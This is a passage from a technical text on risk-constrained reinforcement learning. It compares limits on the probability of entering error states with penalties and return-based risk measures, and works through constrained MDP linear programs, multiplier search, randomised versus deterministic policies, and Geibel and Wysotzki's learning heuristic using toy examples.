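*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) includes a test closer to error states, in which an agent should avoid lava. When the experimenters added the weighted penalty directly to the reward, the smallest non-zero weight they tried, 0.01, already brought visits to lava close to the minimum. A second way of combining the same terms allowed more visits to lava at weights up to 0.5 when a battery-related penalty was also switched on. In either case, an engineer can't infer the risk from the weight. As Ayton and Williams point out, someone has to compute or measure a policy's risk separately to find out whether the policy meets a limit.

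### Whether a limit avoids putting a price on harm

Geibel and Wysotzki write that it seems inappropriate to count both explosions and yield in a chemical plant's return, for example when human lives are affected, but they don't argue the point further. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) can help make it more precise. According to that paper, a single reward can encode only goals that rule out incomparable and incommensurable values. An owner who believes that no amount of product makes up for a death can't express this with a finite penalty, because a large enough gain in yield would outweigh it.

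However, a limit on risk also implies a penalty for errors. With ω = 0.05, the owner of the vehicle gives up the short route, and with it 3 units of return, to avoid 0.06 errors per run. This makes sense only if avoiding an error is worth at least 50 units of return. The owner may never have considered what avoiding an accident is worth, but anyone who knows the routes can calculate this minimum from the limit.

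The Lagrange multiplier is optimisation theory's general tool for this. It measures how much return the agent would gain if the limit were slightly looser. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* describes the best multipliers as conversion factors that merge several rewards into one. The post also explains that an agent that maximises the merged reward may still miss the solution of the constrained problem, because other policies can do equally well on the merged reward. For instance, with a multiplier of 44.4, the short and long routes score equally on the merged reward, but the short one breaks the limit.

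The implied price also depends on the size of the returns. If the vehicle's cargo were worth ten times as much, so that every return rose tenfold, the same 5% limit would imply a price of at least 500 per error. Two depots under one limit could therefore give up very different amounts of return to prevent the same accident. Their owner could perhaps prevent more accidents for the same total loss of return by tightening the limit at the depot that gives up less per accident prevented and loosening it at the other.

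In the three-route example, no single penalty per error is consistent with choosing the middle route. An owner who prefers it to the short route must count an error as a loss of at least 50 units of return. Preferring it to the long route means accepting 0.03 extra errors for 1 unit of return, so the same owner must count an error as a loss of at most 33.3 units.

Decision theorists would regard this as a defect. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) show in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that constrained MDPs can violate two of the axioms behind expected utility. One of them, independence, requires that a preference between two options stay the same when a coin toss may replace either option with the same third one. In the example of the three routes, suppose a fair coin decides whether the vehicle goes out or stays in the depot, where it earns nothing and risks nothing. Without the coin,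 the owner prefers the middle route because the short one breaks the limit. With the coin, the short route has a risk of 0.05 and a return of 5, and the middle route has a risk of 0.02 and a return of 3.5. Both are now within the limit, so the owner prefers the short route for its higher return. If the coin then sends the vehicle out and the owner applies the limit again, the preference switches back to the middle route.

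The other axiom, continuity, requires that when someone ranks three options, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good to them as the second. The owner ranks the middle route first, the long route second and the forbidden short route last. A lottery that picks the middle route with probability 5/6 and the short one otherwise has a risk of exactly 0.05 and a return of 7.5, so it beats the long route. If the probability of the middle route is any lower, the risk exceeds the limit and the lottery ranks below the long route. No lottery between the middle and short routes is therefore exactly as good as the long route, which violates continuity.

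A risk limit describes what people value rather poorly, since it rules out a route with a risk of 0.051 even if its return is 1,000. But a limit can also serve as a commitment to other people. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a stated level is a claim that is either true or false, so outsiders can check it, contest it and see when someone relaxes it. Lowering a penalty, by contrast, can be mistaken for routine tuning. In the three-route example, lowering the penalty from 50 to 40 looks harmless, but it moves the vehicle from the long route to the short one and raises the risk from 0.01 to 0.10.

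A penalty is the better choice when the harm has a known price. If the only possible error is a cracked windscreen that costs 30 units to replace, the owner should deduct 30. The short route is then worth 7 units and the middle route 5.8, so a 5% limit would cost the owner 1.2 units per run without protecting anyone. Ramirez and colleagues also favour penalties for soft preferences and for quantities without a clear threshold, where a hard limit may draw a sharper boundary than the problem warrants.

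Ayton and Williams propose a compromise in which the permitted risk rises with the expected reward, though never at an increasing rate. Their example is an underwater vehicle collecting samples in the oceans of Europa, a moon of Jupiter. A fixed risk limit would not suit planners who accept more danger only for a more valuable mission. A low limit would keep the vehicle away from obstacles even if the most interesting samples were next to them, while a high limit would let it go close to obstacles for samples that are hardly better.

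When people may get hurt, both a penalty and a limit involve a trade-off between harm and return, so Geibel and Wysotzki's objection to pricing supports a limit less strongly than it first seems to. A limit still has a more modest advantage because it is stated as a probability of harm, which the people at risk can understand and dispute more easily than a penalty's exchange rate between lives and tonnes.

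### Measures of the return's spread and bad tail

Other approaches to risk measure how much the return R varies between runs, or how low it can get. Suppose policy A always returns 5 but enters an error state in 30% of runs, while policy B returns 4 or 6 equally often and never enters an error state. A could be the policy of a delivery robot that is rewarded only for delivering parcels and sometimes hits a pedestrian after the last delivery.

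| Measure | Definition | A | B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expected return | average of R over all runs | 5 | 5 | tie |
| mean minus variance | E[R] − k · Var(R), here with k = 1 | 5 | 4 | A |
| exponential utility | (1/β) · log E[exp(βR)], here with β = −1 | 5 | 4.57 | A |
| worst case | lowest return that can occur | 5 | 4 | A |
| conditional value at risk (CVaR) | average return in the worst fraction α of runs, here with α = 0.1 | 5 | 4 | A |
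| downside risk | average shortfall of R below a target, here 5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| error probability ρ | probability of ever entering an error state | 0.30 | 0 | B |

Whatever their settings, none of these measures can detect A's errors, because the errors do not affect A's return. B's return equals A's plus a fair bet of 1 unit. Every risk-averse measure of the return either ranks B below A because of this bet or ranks the two equally, for example when the target is below 4 or CVaR covers all runs. A setting that favours variable returns, such as exponential utility with a positive β, would rank B first, but only because B has a chance of returning 6.

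Geibel and Wysotzki found the same weakness in a simulated grid of 36 squares, where the agent earns 1 for reaching either of two goals and nothing otherwise. Error states line two edges of the grid, and a move goes in the wrong direction with probability 0.21. All policies have the same worst case, so the worst-case criterion can't distinguish between them. A policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goals as fast as possible, so variance didn't identify the risky policy either. A return-based method also proved unsuitable for their feed-tank task.

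A simple example helps explain the result on variance. If a run earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the variance of the return is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 whether the policy succeeds 95% of the time or fails 95% of the time. An agent that maximises mean minus variance would still head for the goals, because reaching them raises the mean.

Penalising variance also makes the agent's task harder. Bowling and colleagues describe a process that first gives a random reward of 0 or 1 and then lets the agent choose a second reward of 0 or 1. If both random outcomes are equally likely, an agent that always chooses 1 gets a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If k is above 2, the agent does better to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. To do this, it has to remember the first reward, and it gives up a unit of reward in half of the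 runs. An agent that minimises the error probability doesn't need to remember past rewards, because they don't affect the chance of a future error.

### When the two families agree

The return-based measures can reflect errors if the errors reduce the return. If the designer deducts 100 from A's return in every run with an error, A returns 5 in 70% of runs and −95 in the other 30%. Its mean falls to −25, its variance rises to 2,100, and B now ranks first on every measure in the table.

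If every run with an error has a negative return and every run without one has a positive return, then the probability of a negative return equals ρ, and a limit on one is a limit on the other. Discounting can make the two probabilities differ, because a late error may leave the return positive. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 100 after 50 steps reduces the return by only about half a unit.

The other measures are affected by errors but don't measure how likely they are. A's worst case is −95 whether it errs in 30% of runs or in one run in a million. Geibel and Wysotzki assume that an agent generally can't avoid error states completely, in which case a worst-case criterion is of little use for distinguishing a fairly safe policy from a dangerous one. CVaR over the worst 5% of runs is −95 for any error probability of 5% or more, because all of those runs contain errors, and it improves only when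 the probability is lower. If A's risk were 1%, a fifth of the worst runs would contain an error, and CVaR would be 0.2 · (−95) + 0.8 · 5 = −15.

### What the error probability leaves out

The error probability counts an explosion and a blown fuse equally if both are in Φ. CVaR reflects severity if the return includes the damage. If two plants have the same chance of an accident, the one with the worse accidents has the lower CVaR. The error probability also does not depend on when an accident happens, though the timing may matter to an owner who plans to install better safety equipment next year.

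Losses that don't involve an error state don't affect the risk. Suppose policy C returns 70 or −50 with equal probability, policy D always returns 9, and neither ever enters an error state. An agent that maximises expected return under a risk limit will choose C, with its mean of 10, however strict the limit is and even if a loss of 50 would ruin the owner.

To deal with this, the owner can keep the limit on ρ but replace the expected return with an objective such as CVaR, although the agent can then no longer use the simple recursion for V. Alternatively, the owner can designate ruin as an error state, much as García and Fernández did with bankruptcy in their simulated company. The state then has to include the running total of gains and losses to satisfy the Markov condition.

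## The constrained problem with two criteria and its solutions

The limit on risk has to hold in a set X′ of starting states, which the designer chooses. X′ can contain every state outside Φ and Γ, or only the one state in which all runs start. If D(x) is the probability that a run starts in x, then Geibel and Wysotzki ask for a policy that solves the problem

maximise Σ D(x) · V(x), subject to ρ(x) ≤ ω for every x in X′,

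where the sum runs over X′. The value V is the first criterion and the risk ρ is the second.

### Testing whether a feasible policy exists

A feasible policy exists if the minimum risk ρ* is at most ω in every state of X′. One computation is enough to check this, because a single policy attains ρ* from all states. If ρ* exceeds ω in some state of X′, the owner has to accept a higher ω, remove that state from X′ or change the plant.

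The limit may also make no difference. Schmid and colleagues check for this by finding the lowest risk among the policies with the highest return. If that risk is at most ω, a policy that attains it solves the constrained problem. In Geibel and Wysotzki's grid of 36 squares, with ω = 0.13, the minimum-risk policy meets the limit from all 25 squares that are not error states, so the problem is feasible. The highest-return policy exceeds the limit from two of those squares, so the limit does restrict the agent.

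### A limit for every start or for the average start

A weaker requirement is that the average risk, Σ D(x) · ρ(x), be at most ω. Geibel, in *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints* (2006), uses averages of this kind. He notes that a limit on the risk from every starting state implies the same limit on the average, but not the other way round.

Suppose half of the toy plant's runs start in the normal state and half start hot. The policy "low heat when normal, keep running when hot" has a risk of 0 from the normal state and 0.1 from the hot state, so its average risk is 0.05. It meets a 5% limit on the average risk and has an average return of 20.1 tonnes. If the 5% limit applies to each starting state instead, the operator of a hot plant can keep running only half of the time, which reduces the return from that state to 10.1 tonnes.

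The average risk also depends on how often each start occurs. If 80% of runs started hot, the same policy on the same plant would have an average risk of 0.08. A limit on the average may suit an owner who counts accidents across many plants, but people who live next to a plant that starts hot will care more about the limit on risk from a hot start.

### What a random choice adds

In the example of the three routes, the owner accepts a risk of 0.05, and the best single route within this limit is the middle one, with a return of 7. A vehicle that draws the short route with probability 4/9 and the long route with probability 5/9 does better:

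expected return = 4/9 · 10 + 5/9 · 6 = 7.78

risk = 4/9 · 0.10 + 5/9 · 0.01 = 0.05.

The risk here is the probability before the draw, and a vehicle that has drawn the short route faces 0.10.

The earlier plot, with risk on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical one, shows why no other draw beats this one. By varying the probabilities of the three routes, the vehicle can reach every point in the triangle that has the routes as its corners. The risk limit is a vertical line at 0.05, and only points on or to the left of it are feasible. The highest feasible point is where this line crosses the triangle's upper edge, which connects the long route to the short one. The middle route lies below this edge, so the best draw doesn't use it.

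If the owner changes ω, the best return moves along the top of the triangle. No policy is feasible when ω is below 0.01. Between 0.01 and 0.10, each extra percentage point of permitted risk adds 0.44 to the return, and raising ω above 0.10 does not increase the return further.

The same picture applies to larger problems. A mixed policy picks one of several deterministic policies at random at the start and follows it to the end. Schmid and colleagues prove that the points mixed policies can reach form the convex hull of the deterministic policies' points, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. They also rely on the known result that for every policy that makes random choices during the run, some mixed policy has the same return and risk.

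The best feasible point lies on the upper boundary of this region, where two deterministic policies are enough. Schmid and colleagues state that two are enough to reach any point of the region, which is too strong in general because a point inside the triangle of routes requires all three.

### A linear program over expected visits

Finding the best mixture by listing all deterministic policies is impractical in most models. A model with 30 states and 3 actions in each has 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, stationary deterministic policies. A linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all constraints are linear, needs only 90 unknowns for the same model. Geibel describes the method as adding one constraint for the second criterion to the usual linear program for an MDP.

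The unknowns are y(x, u), the expected number of times that a run visits state x and takes action u there. For an undiscounted return, the program is

maximise Σ r(x, u) · y(x, u)

subject to Σ y(x′, u) = D(x′) + Σ p(x′ | x, u) · y(x, u) for every x′ outside Φ and Γ,

Σ p(Φ | x, u) · y(x, u) ≤ ω,

and y(x, u) ≥ 0.

The second line is the flow balance. The sum on its left runs over the actions in x′ and gives the expected number of visits to x′. The right side adds the runs that start in x′ to the arrivals from other states or x′ itself. In the third line, p(Φ | x, u) is the probability that action u leads from x directly into an error state. A run enters Φ at most once, so the expected number of entries is the risk. The risk limit therefore adds only one row to the program.

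Suppose a drone must land and can choose a fast or a slow approach at each attempt. Its reward is 10 for landing, minus 1 for each attempt.

| Approach | Lands | Has to try again | Crashes | Expected reward per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 7.0 |
| slow | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 3.9 |

Let f and s be the expected numbers of fast and slow attempts. With ω = 0.05, the program is

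maximise 7f + 3.9s

subject to f + s = 1 + 0.15f + 0.50s and 0.05f + 0.01s ≤ 0.05.

Always choosing the fast approach returns 8.24, but its risk of 0.059 exceeds the limit of 0.05. The risk constraint therefore holds with equality at the best solution, and the two equations give f = 10/11 and s = 5/11, with a return of 8.14. To turn the visits into a policy, the engineer divides each y(x, u) by the total number of visits to x. Here f/(f + s) = 2/3, so the drone should choose the fast approach with probability 2/3 at every attempt.

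The drone can get the same return and risk in other ways. It can choose at random once, before the first attempt, between using the fast approach on every attempt (with probability 17/22) and using the slow one on every attempt. Or it can choose the fast approach with probability 10/11 on the first attempt and always use the slow one after that.

The program needs several assumptions:

- The states and actions are finite in number, and the engineer knows the transition probabilities.
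- Every policy ends with certainty. Otherwise the number of visits can be infinite, as for the toy plant on low heat.
- The limit applies to the average risk over the starting distribution D. For a limit on each start, the engineer can solve one program per starting state if the policy may depend on where the run began.
- The return and the risk use the same discount factor. If that factor is γ < 1, it appears in front of the arrivals in the flow balance. The risk row, multiplied by γ, then measures discounted risk instead of risk.

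### How much randomisation is needed

The agent also needs to choose at random between two actions in at most one state, and the policy can be deterministic everywhere else. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more positive unknowns than rows. This program has one flow row per state and one row for the risk. Every state that the process can visit needs at least one positive y(x, u), so at most one state can have two.

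Feinberg and Shwartz proved a general version of this result in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996), for processes that may have infinitely many states. With M constraints and a common discount factor, there is an optimal randomised stationary policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one.

A policy that randomises in only one state may still make many random choices, because the process can return to that state. The drone, for example, makes a new random choice at every attempt. In *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995), Feinberg and Shwartz noted that a randomised stationary policy can require infinitely many such choices over time. They constructed best policies that change over time, for which the number of constraints also limits the randomisation within any single run. Randomising only on the drone's first attempt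 is a policy of this kind.

### When the return is discounted and the risk is not

Geibel and Wysotzki allow a discounted return together with an undiscounted risk, a combination the linear program above doesn't cover. The return depends on visits weighted by γᵗ, whereas the risk depends on unweighted visits. One could include both as unknowns, but they would have to come from the same policy, and this condition isn't linear. Geibel (2006) describes problems with unequal discount factors as relatively rare and very difficult to solve, and considers only a common factor.

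The best policy also changes form. In the toy plant, suppose the run starts in the normal state, γ is 0.9, and the owner accepts a 5% chance of an explosion. In the following table, the operator always keeps the plant running when it is hot.

| Heat used when the plant is normal | V (tonnes) | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| low heat for ever | 20.0 | 0 |
| full heat on day 1, low heat afterwards | 22.0 | 0.020 |
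| full heat on days 1 and 2, low heat afterwards | 23.5 | 0.036 |
| full heat on days 1 to 3, low heat afterwards | 24.9 | 0.052 |
| full heat for ever | 35.2 | 1 |

Two days of full heat keep the risk within the limit, and three raise it just above. If the operator uses full heat on the third day with probability 0.85, the risk is 0.05 and the value is 24.7 tonnes.

No stationary policy within the risk limit, even a randomized one, produces more than 20.0 tonnes. Under a stationary policy, an operator who ever uses full heat has to keep using it with the same probability, so the plant becomes hot repeatedly until it stops or explodes. To keep the risk at 5%, the operator would have to stop the plant on about two in three hot days, and the lost production would outweigh the gain from full heat.

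Discounting causes the switch to low heat. The policies with two and three days of full heat both maximise V − 82.5ρ, so no policy with a risk of 5% or less has a higher value than the mixture of the two. This expression counts an explosion as a loss of 82.5 tonnes whenever it happens, whereas a tonne produced later counts for less. Measured in tonnes produced on the same day, the loss is 82.5 on the first day, about 102 on the third and 113 on the fourth. One more day of full heat, followed by low heat, adds the equivalent of 2.04 tonnes produced that day to the value and 0.02 to the risk, so it is worth doing only while the loss from an explosion is below 102 tonnes.

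In the earlier example, where half of the runs started hot, applying the 5% limit to every start instead of to the average over starts lowers the best average return from 20.1 tonnes to (24.7 + 10.1)/2 = 17.4 tonnes.

In *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* (1999), Feinberg and Shwartz gave an algorithm for minimising one discounted cost while keeping another, with a different discount factor, under a limit. By Geibel and Wysotzki's summary, some optimal policy may randomise and change over time up to some step n, but is deterministic and stationary from then on. The plant policy has this form, with a single random choice on the third day. Geibel and Wysotzki couldn't use the algorithm because the result requires both discount factors to be below 1, and the factor for risk is 1.

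A factor of 1 can even mean that there is no best policy. Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints*, consider an agent that must reach a target with the highest possible probability at the lowest discounted cost. In their example, the agent can wait at no cost or move to the target at a cost of 1. If it moves with probability δ > 0 at each step, it reaches the target with certainty, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the expected cost is about 0.092 for δ = 0.01 and 0.010 for δ = 0.001. The cost can be made arbitrarily close to 0, but at δ = 0 the agent never arrives. Savas and colleagues show that stationary policies can always get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible cost in their problem.

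A limit on entering error states doesn't cause this problem in a finite model with a discounted return. Consider a sequence of feasible policies whose values approach the best possible one. Some subsequence of them converges to a limiting policy. For any k, each policy in the sequence enters an error state within k steps with probability at most ω. The same is true of the limiting policy, because this probability depends on only finitely many choices. Since this holds for every k, the limiting policy's risk is at most ω. Its value is the best possible, because discounting makes late differences between policies negligible. The problem arises in the example of Savas and colleagues because the agent has to reach a destination and the limiting policy never gets it there.

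An engineer can compute a policy by making time part of the state, so that "normal on day 3" and "normal on day 4" are different states. The reward for each state can then include the factor γᵗ. Feinberg and Shwartz show in *Mixed Criteria* that adding time to the state turns a problem with several discount factors into a standard one.

The enlarged model is infinite, but the engineer can cut it off after N steps and let the agent follow a minimum-risk policy from then on, counting the remaining risk ρ* toward the risk limit. In the plant, cutting the model off after 100 days loses almost nothing, because later production has a total discounted value of at most 0.001 tonnes. However, the linear program then has about 100 times as many unknowns.

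### Solving for a multiplier and mixing two policies

Schmid and colleagues solve the problem with a fixed number of steps N. They minimise a cost subject to a required probability of staying safe, which corresponds to 1 − ω. Their method, stated in terms of return and risk, has five steps.

1. Add the safety bit b to the state, as described earlier for errors that do not end the run. Its expected value at the end is 1 − ρ. If an error ends the run, the terminal state already carries this information.
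2. Choose a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 and replace the constrained problem with the task of maximising V − λρ.
3. Solve this task by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step. The value at the end is the final reward plus λb. At each earlier step k, the value of (x, b) is the largest sum, over the actions u, of the reward at step k and the average value at step k + 1. The result is a deterministic policy that depends on the state, the bit and the step.
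4. Compute the policy's risk. If it is above ω, λ was too small. If it is at most ω, try a smaller λ. Each time, take the midpoint between the largest multiplier known to be too small and the smallest one known to be large enough. This procedure is called bisection.
5. Mix the last policy that was too risky, with risk ρ₁, and the last feasible one, with risk ρ₂. Draw the riskier policy with probability (ω − ρ₂)/(ρ₁ − ρ₂), so that the overall risk is exactly ω.

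Bisection works because a larger multiplier never leads to a higher risk. Suppose policy 1 is best for λ₁ and policy 2 is best for a larger λ₂. Then V₁ − λ₁ρ₁ ≥ V₂ − λ₁ρ₂ and V₂ − λ₂ρ₂ ≥ V₁ − λ₂ρ₁. Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(ρ₁ − ρ₂) ≥ 0, so ρ₂ can't exceed ρ₁.

The search starts between 0 and a multiplier that is certain to be large enough, which Schmid and colleagues calculate as the difference in return between the best policy and the safest one, divided by ω − ρ*. For the three routes, this is (10 − 6)/(0.05 − 0.01) = 100. The midpoint, 50, selects the long route, which is feasible. The next midpoint, 25, selects the short route, which is infeasible. Mixing these two with probabilities 4/9 and 5/9 already gives the best possible result.

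The algorithm can't detect this yet, so it continues bisecting until its error bound is small enough. After M bisections, the return is below the best possible by at most 0.25 · (1/2)ᴹ times the width of the starting interval. For a width of 100, the bound is 6.25 after 2 bisections and about 0.00002 after 20.

Because the method tracks the step k, the rewards can depend on k, so an engineer can discount the rewards without discounting the risk. Schmid and colleagues also allow continuous states, though in practice they divide the state space into a grid.

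They compared their method with an earlier one that has no safety bit and adds λ for every unsafe step. The earlier method therefore limits the sum of the error probabilities at the individual steps, which can be much larger than the probability of at least one error. In a simulation of a steered vehicle with ω = 0.4, the earlier method reached a cost of 5,822 and the new one reached 4,122.

Bisection gets closer to the right multiplier but may never reach it. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) replaces bisection with two linear programs. The first solves for the multiplier λ and the state values together. Its λ is exactly optimal, but some of its state values may be wrong because only the starting state's value appears in the objective. The second program keeps λ fixed and corrects these values by including all states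 in the objective. Several policies may be optimal for this λ. The method finds the lowest-cost policy and the safest policy among them, and mixes the two if the lowest-cost one is too risky.

In one test, a vehicle had to stay out of unsafe regions for 15 steps, with the risk limited to ω = 0.10 and a cost based on its speed. The safest policy had a risk of 5.3% and a cost of 11.87, while the best policy within the limit had a risk of 10.0% and a cost of 3.63. In another test, the vehicle had to reach a target with a probability of at least 60%. The method met this requirement at a cost of 12.55 by mixing a policy that succeeded 64.0% of the time at a cost of 13.57 with one that succeeded 51.7% of the time at a cost of 10.45.

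These figures apply to a grid of 11 × 11 states. When Schmid and colleagues simulated the original continuous vehicle 10,000 times with the first policy, its risk was 13.7% instead of 10%. The solution is exact only for the approximate model, so keeping the actual risk to 10% would require a finer grid or a lower ω.

### The price of a deterministic policy

Geibel and Wysotzki restrict their method to stationary deterministic policies because this is more efficient and makes the agent's behaviour easier to predict. They point out that, with this restriction, there may be no policy that is best from every starting state in X′. The average over D still ranks the policies, but the highest-ranked policy may do badly from some starting states.

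The restriction can also reduce the return. For the three routes, the return falls from 7.78 to 7. The drone has to use the slow approach every time, which gives a return of 7.80 instead of 8.14. A drone that can count its attempts recovers part of the loss without random choices. If it makes the first attempt slowly and all later ones fast, its return is 8.02 at a risk of 0.039. It can't start with a fast attempt, because the risk would be 0.053 even if all later attempts were slow.

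Multipliers are less reliable here too. As Schmid and colleagues note, the region of points that deterministic policies reach can have dents, and neither a multiplier nor a penalty can select a policy inside a dent, such as the middle route.

Finding the best deterministic policy can also take far more computation. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) gives a short proof for a related problem, in which the agent must keep the total cost of a run within a budget with a given probability. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items with given values and weights to maximize their total value without exceeding a weight limit. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

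Suppose a courier receives one of n jobs, each equally likely, and can accept or decline it. Job j pays vⱼ on average and leads to a crash, the error state, with probability wⱼ. A deterministic policy is a list of jobs to accept. Its value is the sum of their vⱼ divided by n, and its risk is the sum of their wⱼ divided by n. Finding the best list with risk at most ω is therefore a knapsack problem with capacity nω.

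The problem becomes easy if the courier can randomize. The courier accepts jobs in order of pay per unit of risk until the permitted risk is used up, and accepts the last one only with some probability. Suppose three jobs pay 6, 5 and 5, with crash probabilities of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.06. With ω = 0.05, the crash probabilities of the accepted jobs can total at most 0.15. The best deterministic courier accepts the second and third jobs and earns 3.33 on average. A courier who always accepts the third job and accepts the first with probability 0.9 earns 3.47 on average.

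Other versions of the problem are also computationally hard. Savas and colleagues show that it is NP-complete to decide whether some stationary deterministic policy both reaches a target with the highest possible probability and keeps its discounted cost below a given level. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) proves NP-hardness for deterministic policies in constrained MDPs with a finite or infinite horizon.

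An approximate solution may be easier to find. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives an approximation scheme for deterministic policies under a limit on expected cost, and reports that problems that limit the probability of exceeding a cost budget are hard to approximate. Since risk is an expected cost once the designer has labelled the error states, a limit on ρ seems to be the easier kind. Savas and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, to find an exact solution. Standard software can solve small cases of their problem this way, but large ones become intractable.

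The return lost by using a deterministic policy depends on the model. Geibel compared the linear program with a method restricted to deterministic policies on 20 randomly generated MDPs with 2 to 50 states. To his surprise, the two performed about equally well, and the linear program's policies rarely contained random choices. With a limit on an expected cost, at most one state needs a random choice, and a model with dozens of states usually has many deterministic policies whose expected cost is close to any given limit. The example with three routes is unfavourable to deterministic policies because the vehicle makes only one decision among three options. Geibel notes that one can construct other models in which the linear program does better.

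## Learning a policy with bounded risk by trial and error

The linear program and the search for a multiplier both require the transition probabilities. In 2001, Geibel proposed an algorithm that learns from experience instead, and in 2005, Geibel and Wysotzki described it in detail. They called it a heuristic because it is not guaranteed to find the best feasible policy.

### Two tables and one score

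The agent keeps two tables. One contains its estimates of Q(x, u), the expected return after action u in state x. The other contains its estimates of ρ(x, u), the probability of an error after the same action. To choose an action, the agent combines them into a score:

score(x, u) = ξ · Q(x, u) − ρ(x, u).

When the weight ξ is 0, an action's score depends only on its risk, and a larger ξ gives the return more influence. If two actions have the same score, the agent takes the one with the higher Q-value. This tie-break matters most at ξ = 0. In the toy plant, for example, an operator who always stops a hot plant runs no risk with either heat setting in the normal state, so the tie-break selects low heat, which has the higher Q-value.

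After every step, the agent updates both tables. Suppose it took action u in state x, received the reward r and the cost r̄, and arrived in x′. Let u* be the action with the best score in x′. The updates are

Q(x, u) ← (1 − α) · Q(x, u) + α · [r + γ · Q(x′, u*)]

ρ(x, u) ← (1 − α) · ρ(x, u) + α · [r̄ + ρ(x′, u*)].

The update for Q is the same as in Q-learning, except that u* is the action with the best score rather than the highest Q-value. The update for ρ has the same form but no discount factor. The cost r̄ is 1 on the step that leaves an error state and 0 on all others.

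For a worked example, let ξ = 0.02, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the operator of the toy plant has these estimates:

| State | Action | Q | ρ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | low heat | 22 | 0 | 0.440 |
| normal | full heat | 24 | 0.03 | 0.450 |
| hot | keep running | 20 | 0.12 | 0.280 |
| hot | stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the normal state, full heat has the better score. The operator applies it, gets 4 tonnes, and finds the plant hot the next day. In the hot state, "keep running" has the better score, so both updates use its entries:

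Q(normal, full heat) = 0.9 · 24 + 0.1 · (4 + 0.9 · 20) = 23.8

ρ(normal, full heat) = 0.9 · 0.03 + 0.1 · (0 + 0.12) = 0.039.

The new score of full heat is 0.02 · 23.8 − 0.039 = 0.437, just below the 0.440 for low heat, so the operator now prefers low heat in the normal state.

Both updates must use the same u*. If each table used its own best action, the Q-table would be updated as if the operator kept a hot plant running, and the risk table as if the operator stopped it. Full heat would then look as productive as continuing to run and as safe as stopping, but no policy achieves both.

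### The search for the weight

The user sets only the risk threshold ω, and the algorithm looks for the weight ξ itself:

1. Start with ξ = 0 and learn until the policy is stable. The result approximates a minimum-risk policy. If its risk is above ω in some state of X′, the problem has no feasible policy.
2. Raise ξ by a small amount ε. Set the learning rate α back to 1 and let it shrink again, but keep the old tables as the starting point.
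3. Learn until the policy is stable again, and check its risk in every state of X′.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the risk in some state exceeds ω. The result is the policy from before the limit was broken.

The search is meant to give the return as much influence as the risk limit allows, but it can miss the best feasible policy, even among deterministic policies.

One reason is that a weighted sum, like a penalty, can't select the middle of the vehicle's three routes. With ω = 0.05, the search starts with the long route. When ξ passes 0.0225, it jumps to the short route, which breaks the limit. The search therefore returns the long route, although the middle one is feasible and has a higher return.

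The step ε can also be too large. If the middle route returned 8, it would have the best score for any ξ between 0.015 and 0.03. A search with steps of 0.04 would skip this range and miss the route.

With several starting states, the search stops as soon as the risk from one of them exceeds the limit, even if the agent might have been able to take more risk from the others for a higher return. Geibel and Wysotzki conjectured that a separate weight for each state, or a wider class of policies, would give better results.

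The risk limit also applies only to the finished policy, not to the number of errors the agent makes while learning. As with ordinary Q-learning, the agent should therefore learn in a simulator if the real process is dangerous.

### When the learning converges

If the weight ξ is fixed, the model is finite, and return and risk share a discount factor, learning converges to a policy that is optimal for the weighted objective. Under these conditions, the score is the action value of an ordinary MDP with reward ξr − r̄, so the usual convergence results for Q-learning apply.

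If the common factor is 1, Geibel and Wysotzki also require either that every policy ends with certainty, or that at least one does and every policy that might run forever has an infinitely bad score. Without such a condition, updates can fail to correct wrong entries. For example, any number satisfies the risk equation for a normal plant on low heat, so if the risk entry is 0.5 and low heat has the best score, every update leaves it at 0.5.

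Geibel's original problem, which combines a discounted return with an undiscounted risk, is harder. The 2005 paper contains only a conjecture that learning converges, possibly to a suboptimal policy, if the process can never return to a state it has left. In such a process, the entries can settle backwards from the last states. If the process can return to earlier states, the agent may switch between policies indefinitely.

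The toy plant shows how this can happen. Let ξ = 0.02, and suppose the operator computes both tables exactly for the current policy before changing any action. This simplifies real learning, where the tables change a little at every step.

| Current policy (normal / hot) | Reason to change it | Next policy |
|---|---|---|
| low heat / keep running | one day of full heat adds 2.04 tonnes, worth 0.041 in the score, and only 0.02 of risk | full heat / keep running |
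| full heat / keep running | an explosion is now certain, so running a hot plant scores 0.65 − 1 = −0.35, and stopping it scores 0 | full heat / stop |
| full heat / stop | the risk is 0, low heat produces more, and running a hot plant for a day scores 0.31 − 0.10 = 0.21 | low heat / keep running |

After three changes, the operator is back at the start. Each change would be an improvement if it lasted only one day, but a stationary policy repeats it every day. As the previous section showed, the best plan for this plant uses full heat for a few days and low heat afterwards. No stationary policy can do that, so the operator keeps cycling through the same three changes.

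Geibel and Wysotzki also saw oscillations in preliminary experiments. They reported that the policies in between were sensible, but left open how useful the result is in general.

Discounting the risk removes the problem because return and risk then have the same discount factor. It also corrects the wrong entry of 0.5, which now shrinks a little with each day of low heat. But discounted risk understates the real risk. At ξ = 0.02, the toy plant's operator settles on "full heat, keep running", which is certain to end in an explosion.

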